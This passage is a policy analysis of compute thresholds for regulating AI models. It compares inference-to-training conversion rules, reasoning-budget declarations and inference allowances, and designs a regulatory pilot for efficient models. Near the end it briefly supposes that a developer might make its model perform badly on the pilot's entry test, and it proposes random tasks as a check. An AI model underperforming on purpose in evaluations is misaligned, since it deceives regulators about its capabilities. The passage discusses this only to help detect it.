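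The formula can give lower scores to the models that a regulator most wants to find. With Ord's weights and answers of 1,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 scores 34.2 and gpt-oss-120b scores 33.8, although Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b used about 1.5 times as much training compute. gpt-oss-120b scores lower because it needs only a seventh as much computation per token. A developer could therefore lower a model's score by reducing the computation it needs per token, even if the model reasoned for just as long and answered just as well. Counting inference as a multiple of the model's ordinary budget, as Ord does, avoids this problem.

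### One model, many legal totals

A model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the figure for DeepSeek-V3, could be run at 1,000 times its ordinary inference budget, for example by generating a million tokens on a problem instead of a thousand. The table converts that increase into training compute under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Equivalent increase in training compute | Total counted (FLOP) | Position |
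|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of inference per order of training | 1,000 times | 3.3 × 10^27 | Above both thresholds |
| 1.4 orders per order | 139 times | 4.6 × 10^26 | Above both |
| 3 orders count as 2 (Pistillo and Villalobos's example) | 100 times | 3.3 × 10^26 | Above both |
| 2 orders per order | 32 times | 1.04 × 10^26 | Above the EU's, and 4 per cent above California's |
| 1.4 orders per order, but no gain beyond a tenfold increase | 5.2 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | Above the EU's only |
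| No gain from extra inference | None | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below both |

Ord's rule of thumb gives 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, almost the same as a rate of 1.4.

The model's training compute is a third of the EU's threshold, so a modest increase in inference would take it across. It would need 3 times its ordinary inference budget at a conversion rate of 1, and 9 times at a rate of 2. California's threshold is 30 times the model's training compute, and the model would cross it at anything from 30 to about 920 times its ordinary budget, depending on the rate. A conversion rule is therefore fairly reliable for models just below a threshold but very unreliable for those far below it, which include the most efficient models.

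The result also depends on the baseline. A model at the Chinchilla ratio with the same training compute as DeepSeek-V3 would have about 166 billion parameters and need 4.5 times as much computation per token. Pistillo and Villalobos propose measuring from that baseline, which reduces the thousandfold increase to about 220-fold. The total then falls to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at a rate of 1.4 and to 4.9 × 10^25 at a rate of 2, which is below California's threshold.

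Training compute is also uncertain, and Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standard method for measuring it. But a 30 per cent error in training compute changes the total by only 30 per cent, while raising the exchange rate from 1.4 to 2 cuts the total by more than three quarters.

A legislature could remove the doubt by writing one exchange rate into the law. Developers would then know how to do the calculation, but the rate would be wrong for most tasks. AISI found large gains from extra inference in advanced mathematics and almost none in medical advice, so the same model with the same budget belongs near the top of the table for mathematics and at the bottom for medical advice. A fixed rate would also become outdated as developers found better ways to use inference. These errors make the total too uncertain to determine on its own whether a developer has broken the law.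 A regulator could still reasonably use it to choose which models to test first, or the law could use it to create a presumption that the developer may rebut.

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 measured equivalence by performance. It covered models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. That wording could have covered a highly efficient model without a conversion rate. The final bill instead used fixed figures for compute and cost.

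### Rules that need no exchange rate

Ord's own proposal, in a GovAI paper, avoids the conversion. The rules would cover models above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and also models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, if their developers have trained them to use large amounts of inference. The model in the test case, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall under the rules as soon as it received that training, regardless of whether a user then used ten times or a thousand times the ordinary amount of inference compute.

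The gap between the two thresholds still depends on a judgement about how much inference adds to a model's capability. Setting the second threshold at a hundredth of the first assumes that extra inference can match the effect of up to a hundred times as much training compute. Ruiloba Portilla reports that reasoning improved results on science and mathematics tests by as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, which would support a second threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the first. The proposal also fits California better than the EU. A hundredth of the EU's threshold is 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the European Commission already starts to treat models as general-purpose, so nearly every general-purpose model trained to reason would face the duties meant for systemic risk.

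Ord's condition about training will exclude fewer models as reasoning becomes a standard feature. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and both gpt-oss models already have it. If almost every new language model qualifies, the proposal amounts to lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fewer than 40 organisations had developed models above that level at the end of 2024, compared with fewer than 20 above 10^25. Supervising 40 organisations is feasible, though the number has presumably risen since.

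Ord warns that a second threshold would add complexity and blur the clear lines that make the present rules effective. Legislators would have to define how much reasoning training is enough to count, since a developer could add a little to any model. They would also have to decide whether to count only pre-training, as Ord does, or to include reinforcement learning, as California's law does.

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 edition of the machine-learning conference ICML, leaves the thresholds alone and proposes three additional duties:

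- Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for a single call to the model. Signed technical specifications and detailed logs would allow an auditor to check the figure.
- Developers would run their tests for dangerous capabilities at that maximum budget.
- For high-risk applications, providers would keep the model's full written reasoning and show it to auditors on request. They would also disclose training methods that make the written reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

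The provider in the test case would declare a million tokens per call and test the model at that level, without having to translate the result into training compute. Caparelli Piochi's main example, DeepSeek-R1, closely resembles the test case. It was trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and matched the performance OpenAI reported for o1. The proposal would add a specific budget to the EU's Code of Practice, in a technical annex, and would apply the same test to models like R1 if the law covered them.

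A limit for each call is too narrow, however. Some of AISI's cyber tasks took up to 50 million tokens. An agent limited to 100,000 tokens per call can still use that many in 500 calls, and a test of single calls would not show what it could achieve. Caparelli Piochi gives the example of a small model that scores below the danger level when tested alone, but as part of a hacking agent searches for weak points, tries attacks and looks up recently published vulnerabilities. The declared budget should therefore cover a whole task, including all the calls an agent makes.

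Caparelli Piochi adds that the combined inference of such agents can far exceed the compute used to train the model. This can be true of all users together, but not of a single task on this scale. With DeepSeek-V3, 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each take a total of 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP, excluding attention, which is about 1/890,000 of the training compute.

The declaration works only where a provider controls the computers that run the model. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi would accept a statement in the published documentation, but that statement cannot limit what users do. The reforms also leave out distilled models, which can acquire a teacher model's abilities without extra inference. Records of reasoning are useful only if they reflect the computation behind the answer, and ensuring that they do remains an open research problem. Companies could declare budgets and test models at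 those budgets now, but they cannot yet guarantee faithful records, which qualifies the claim that none of the three reforms depends on a research breakthrough.

### Allowances for inference

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want companies to use less inference compute so as to cut emissions and help academics and small companies compete, aims that have little to do with dangerous models. Their scheme copies the markets in which companies trade permits to emit carbon dioxide. It would apply to companies that use more than a set number of FLOP, and only to inference for consumers, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on development would harm research.

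Each year a government would give company i a free allowance:

A_i = O_i × B × C_i

O_i is the number of FLOP the company uses, perhaps averaged over two years. B is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP, and C_i is a factor the government can raise for clean energy or lower after a violation. If the company needs E_i per FLOP, its allowance covers A_i / E_i FLOP. Bornstein and Bedi express B in watts per FLOP, but an annual total requires a unit of energy, such as joules.

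Suppose a company uses 10^27 FLOP a year and C_i is 1. If it needs 20 per cent less energy per FLOP than the benchmark, its allowance is enough for 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, and it can sell the surplus or save it for later. If it needs 20 per cent more, its allowance is enough for only 8.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so it must buy more allowance from other companies or pay a heavy penalty.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that trading compute allowances reduces computation in a simple model. A company that performs x FLOP loses x^−k from imperfect answers, where k is a positive constant, and pays a price a per FLOP. It minimizes its total losses and costs by performing (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) FLOP. If each FLOP also uses an allowance that the company could have sold for b, the optimal amount falls to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). For example, if k is 1 and a and b are both 0.01, it falls from 10 FLOP to 7.1.

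The proof takes the price b as given and covers a single year. Over several years, a company that performs fewer FLOP lowers O_i and so receives a smaller allowance later. Replacing its chips with more efficient ones would not lower O_i, but designing a model that needs fewer FLOP per answer would. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and total FLOP to fall with it. But in their formula, if B and E_i both halve, the company can perform the same number of FLOP as before.

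The scheme would do little to prevent a single dangerous answer. In the test case, generating a million tokens takes 7.4 × 10^16 FLOP, again leaving aside attention. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI uses around 10^27 FLOP a year for inference, more than ten billion times as much. A price on allowances would make every long answer somewhat more expensive, whether it contained a medical explanation or an attack on a power station, and an attacker with one valuable target would pay it. Bornstein and Bedi also briefly suggest another market instrument that is closer to safety regulation. A company would pay a deposit, which would not depend on inference compute, and get it back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set period.

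They also acknowledge two general objections. Regulation may slow growth and burden the small companies they want to help. And if very advanced AI requires huge amounts of computation, a country that restrains its companies may weaken its own security.

### Who could know, and who could change the result

The proposals differ in how early a developer could know its legal position and whether somebody else could later change it.

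| Rule | Known before release? | Could a later user change the result? | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion into training compute | Only if the developer sets a maximum budget | Yes, by using more inference | Low limits, and dividing a job into small requests |
| Weighted sum of logarithms | Only with a maximum budget and agreed weights | Yes, by using more inference | The same, and models with fewer active parameters |
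| Second training threshold | Yes | Yes, by adding reasoning training to an open-weight model | Stopping just below 10^24 FLOP, or leaving reasoning training to others |
| Declared and tested budget | Yes, on the provider's own service | Yes, with open weights or by combining calls | Low limits per call, and testing before raising them |
| Tradable allowances | No, because use accumulates during the year | The model has no status to change, but demand raises the company's use | Efficient chips and cheap energy |

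A user could evade a rule that counts each request separately by splitting the million-token job into 100 requests of 10,000 tokens, each using only ten times the ordinary budget. At a rate of 1.4, the counted total would drop from 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to 1.7 × 10^25, below California's threshold. Splitting the job would not worsen the results if it consists of 100 independent attempts. To prevent this, the rule would have to add up related requests, which is difficult when they go to different providers.

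Pistillo and Villalobos have two doubts about their own rule. First, evasion may be unattractive, because a developer that saves on training has to pay for extra inference every time somebody uses the model. This should deter companies with many customers more than a group that needs a few answers. Second, the rule may be hard to enforce. On their figures for mathematics and coding, even a model trained with 10^22 FLOP could count as crossing the EU's threshold. They found hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2024 and more above 10^22, too many for a regulator to monitor each one's inference.

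Ord's second threshold gives developers the most certainty, since they know how they trained their models. But the reasoning training that triggers it can take little compute. One company could publish an open-weight model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and no reasoning training, and another could add the reasoning training. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether the second company takes on duties for a model it could never have afforded to train.

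A conversion rule lacks a figure for inference compute before release, and a declared maximum could supply one. If the developer in the test case offered customers up to a million tokens, it could calculate its total of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in advance, and no customer could raise it through that service. Nobody can enforce such a maximum for an open-weight model. A regulator could instead use the budget beyond which the model hardly improves. But finding that budget means testing the model on dangerous tasks at large budgets, and the regulator would then already have a direct measurement of what the model can do, which is more reliable than converting the budget into training compute.

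## What a pilot for highly efficient models would involve

A pilot could take such direct measurements on models below a training threshold before a legislature adopts a permanent rule. No government or research group appears to have published a pilot for highly efficient models, so the design here combines existing powers and proposals.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. These included some that advanced the frontier, and some took far less. California requires transparency reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

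The main reply to alarm about efficient models assumed that new dangers would appear first in the largest training runs, which a threshold covers. If McCandlish is right, that reply is much weaker in California. Outsiders cannot confirm his claim. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that governments in all three jurisdictions it examines rely on companies' own compute figures and have no independent technical way to check them. Anthropic gives up a trade secret by making the statement, and a lower threshold would subject more of its models to regulation, but the statement also advertises its efficiency.

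### Powers that reach below a threshold

The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact equal those of models above that threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The AI Act's criteria include the model's size, training data, training compute, benchmark results and number of users. Inference compute is not among them, though benchmark results partly reflect it. The Commission can also change the threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so it could act on a pilot's results without a new law.

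The EU's regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops or tests a product for a limited time under a plan agreed with a regulator, offer useful terms for a pilot. A company that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines but remains liable for harm to others. The sandboxes themselves are a poor place for the pilot, because national authorities run them mainly for products built on AI, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

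California has less room to act. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns by excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to redefine "covered developer" by regulation. The Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026. LawAI, a legal research institute, had urged California's policy advisers to put more emphasis on updating, because efficiency gains, distillation and inference scaling may leave models below a threshold even though they fall within the law's purpose.

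A separate set of recommendations could eventually reach some efficient models. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, which the Governor of California published on 18 November 2026, calls for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. But Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, describes them as standards for every large frontier company. His *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* adds that companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. Much of that research use would be inference, so the state would learn about some of the computation that its present law does not cover. Legislators would have to define AI research tightly enough that companies could not avoid reporting it by calling it something else.

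MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposes the strictest treatment of small models. Under its plan, developers would have to declare training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and get approval for them, while larger runs would be illegal. A pilot can require developers to declare runs without requiring approval, which would prevent some of the models the pilot is meant to study from being trained.

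### The entry test

The pilot needs to find models below a threshold that perform like models above it. With the EU's figures, a model could enter if it met four conditions:

- Its training compute, counted under the Commission's guidelines, is between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP.
- It matches a reference model on most of a set of general tests, with equal spending per task.
- The reference model came out no more than 12 months earlier.
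- The reference model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and at least three times as much as the candidate.

Equal spending stops a developer from presenting the effect of very long reasoning as efficient training. The age limit rules out flattering comparisons with old models, and the factor of three allows for error in the estimates of training compute.

Providers must notify the AI Office of models above 10^25 FLOP, so the office could choose reference models that outsiders cannot identify. It could also ask their providers for exact figures where the factor of three is in doubt. California's law requires no such notice, so a pilot there would depend on companies supplying the information.

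The table shows how the test would work for three models released in 2026. For each, it gives the minimum training compute that a reference model would need.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Minimum for the reference model (FLOP) | Result on present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24, before post-training | 2.9 × 10^25 | Probably enters, unless post-training takes it over the EU's threshold |
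| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Needs a direct comparison with a model above the threshold |
| Solar Open 2 | 9 × 10^23 | 10^25 | Stays out |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged V4-Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. V4-Pro would therefore match a leading model from about September 2025, which is recent enough to serve as a reference. The AI Office would need to check its records to see whether that model took 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If post-training puts V4-Pro above 10^25 FLOP, it belongs under the ordinary rules. The pilot should admit a model whose total is uncertain in this way until its developer settles the count, so that the model does not escape both the pilot and the ordinary rules.

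V4.1-Flash is harder to classify. DeepSeek found it comparable to V4-Pro before post-training, but V4-Pro used only 2.3 times as much compute and may not be above the threshold. Flash did worse than Claude Opus 5.5 in the tests by Yang and colleagues. It could still match a somewhat older model, but the regulator would have to run the tests to find out.

Solar Open 2 would not qualify for the pilot because it matched V4-Pro on only one benchmark, which covers Korean office work, and not on most of a general set. The regulator could reconsider if an independent tester found broader ability.

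A California version would use 10^26 FLOP as its upper limit. Some of the Claude models that McCandlish described would probably enter immediately. Since leading models may now fall on both sides of that limit, a new model should also qualify if it matches one already in the pilot.

### What the regulator would collect

Each developer would first report two figures for training compute, one based on the legal definition and one based on the broader count of Casper and colleagues, which includes work on models used for distillation. A large difference between the two would show that the legal figure leaves out much of the compute that went into the model.

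The regulator would then measure how the model's performance on dangerous tasks changes with the inference budget. Suppose it uses 50 tasks, with three attempts at each of four spending limits:

50 × 3 × ($1 + $10 + $100 + $1,000) = $166,650

Testing 30 models would cost at most about $5 million. Also testing at a limit of $10,000 would cost up to another $1.5 million per model, so the regulator should do this only for models whose results still improve when the limit rises from $100 to $1,000.

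These tests would also give a rough estimate of the useful inference budget. With only 50 tasks, a gain of two percentage points is a single task, so the tests could not reliably measure small improvements. The regulator could treat a model as having levelled off when a tenfold increase in the inference budget adds less than ten percentage points, or measure the useful budget more precisely on large sets of harmless questions.

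Monthly totals of customers' use are unnecessary for this pilot, because they measure a model's reach and not its capability.

Developers should not choose their own testers. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Newsom's panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations itself. The pilot could try this on a small scale, although Wiblin warns that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every major company in depth.

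### Voluntary or compulsory participation

The federal government already has a voluntary scheme that does not select models by training compute. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* describes an order of 2 June 2026 that asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Officials use a classified test of cyber ability to decide which models qualify, and the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision. An efficient model could therefore qualify however little compute its training took. But the scheme covers only cybersecurity, and developers may refuse to take part, though refusing could damage their reputation or bring national security scrutiny.

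The regulator would learn little from a purely voluntary pilot about developers who declined to join. A short compulsory declaration would at least show how many models are eligible. Providers of general-purpose models in the EU must already record their training compute and supply the figure to the AI Office on request. The AI Act exempts many open-weight models from this duty unless they pose systemic risk, but their developers often publish enough detail for outsiders to calculate the figure.

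Testing could be voluntary for closed models, whose developers control access. The regulator can download open-weight models without the developer's consent, and it should test them with their safeguards removed, because users can remove the safeguards too.

A pilot could copy an incentive from California. Under SB 813, a September 2026 law, companies can volunteer for an audit by a state-approved organisation, which can help reduce their legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. It would be safer for the pilot to protect developers from fines for honest mistakes in the declaration than from claims by injured people, because a developer should not gain immunity merely by handing over a model that turns out to be dangerous.

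### Length and confidentiality

Twelve months is a reasonable length for a pilot, with an interim report after six. Efficiency improves so quickly that a three-year trial could end with results about obsolete models. If a test reveals an urgent danger, the regulator should use its existing powers at once.

The regulator would keep exact compute figures and detailed test results confidential, but it could publish the overall findings and a range for each model's training compute, such as 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 provides a precedent because it exempts two kinds of document from California's public records law, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*: reports of critical safety incidents and assessments of risk from internal use. Keeping test details confidential also matters for safety, because a published record of successful attacks would help others repeat them.

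### Results that would settle the question

The regulator should announce in advance what counts as a dangerous score and what it will do with each result. Otherwise supporters and opponents could both claim that the pilot proved them right. A sensible standard for a dangerous score is the capability level at which developers of models above the threshold must add safeguards.

| Result | Decision |
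|---|---|
| Models from several developers reach the dangerous level at $1 or $10 per attempt | Lower the training threshold or test capability directly; large inference budgets add little |
| They reach it only at $100 or $1,000 | Make tests at several budgets permanent |
| None reaches it, and the sample is representative | End the pilot and keep only the short declaration |
| None reaches it, but important developers stayed out | Draw no conclusion, and seek power to compel testing |

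If one model were dangerous, the Commission could justifiably act against it by designating it, but several dangerous models from different developers would show that the threshold has failed.

A pilot that finds no dangerous models could still have missed rare ones. If one eligible model in ten were dangerous, a random sample of 30 would include at least one about 96 per cent of the time. If one in a hundred were, the chance would be only 26 per cent. The pilot could therefore rule out a common problem, but regulators would still have to rely on designation for rare cases.

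### A trial, a law now or no action

The quickest alternative is to lower the threshold. According to McCandlish, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June. The company's draft federal bill uses the same figure. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised changes after safety advocates complained that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

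David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, raised the opposite objection to the bill, warning in October that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) adds that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. McCandlish's statement, made four days after Sacks's latest remarks, undercuts that comparison, because if some leading models took less than 10^26 FLOP, they are within a factor of ten of the threshold.

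A pilot is most useful for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, where there is much less evidence and a fixed rule would cover many more developers and might soon be out of date. California has little to learn from a trial before regulating large developers' models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, because the EU already regulates models of that size and some of them appear to be among the most capable.

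*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of when to regulate as an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. The paper treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. But that evidence will come from companies that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, so it will not show what other developers' efficient models can do.

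The best argument against any pilot is that it takes time. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that some people expect AI systems to be able to train more powerful successors on their own by the summer of 2027. A 12-month pilot would finish too late for that. It should not delay emergency powers or rules for the largest companies, because the case for those measures does not depend on the pilot's results. For smaller models, legislation may be no faster than a pilot. Wiblin notes that a law California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless it wins a two-thirds majority as an urgency measure or passes in a special session. A voluntary pilot that began in early 2027 would produce its interim report before then.

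Doing nothing would save money and spare developers another form, but the Commission would have to rely on news reports, company announcements and occasional outside tests to learn about efficient models. It would have the power to designate these models but would rarely be able to use it.

### Objections to the pilot

Sacks argues that the fixed cost of compliance falls most heavily on small developers. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition would burden fairly harmless models. The pilot's floor of 10^23 FLOP is a hundred times lower than the threshold Sacks opposes. But a developer at that level would report only a few figures it should already know, and most models would fail the entry test. The regulator would pay to test those that passed. California could run the tests on CalCompute, the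 public computing cluster that SB 53 provides for, once it is funded. The pilot would still take up developers' staff time, so the regulator should count the hours and publish them with the results.

Another complaint is that singling out efficient models punishes good engineering. Bornstein and Bedi want policy to reward efficiency, partly because it opens the field to smaller companies. The pilot mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't limit models or automatically impose safety duties. A developer that used more compute to escape the entry test would eventually cross the legal threshold and face heavier duties. It might instead make its model perform badly on the test. The regulator could discourage this by choosing tasks at random and comparing the scores with the model's performance for paying customers.

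Foreign developers are important to the pilot but may ignore it. In mid-2026, Chinese models processed about 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead a major coding ranking. All three models in the entry test above come from China or South Korea. The regulator can test open-weight models without the developer's help, and CAISI has already tested two Chinese ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Closed foreign models are a bigger problem, because their developers could block the testers' accounts.

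Developers who volunteer are also likely to be more careful than those who don't. Suppose 40 models are eligible and the developers of 12 volunteer. If all 12 are safe but three of the other 28 are dangerous, the regulator would find no dangerous models in the pilot, when 7.5 per cent of eligible models are dangerous. The compulsory declaration would reveal the 28 missing models, and the regulator could test any with public weights. For the rest, it could compare the volunteers' size, country and public test scores with those of the developers who refused. If the refusals are concentrated among the most capable models, the regulator should treat the pilot as inconclusive even if every volunteer passes.
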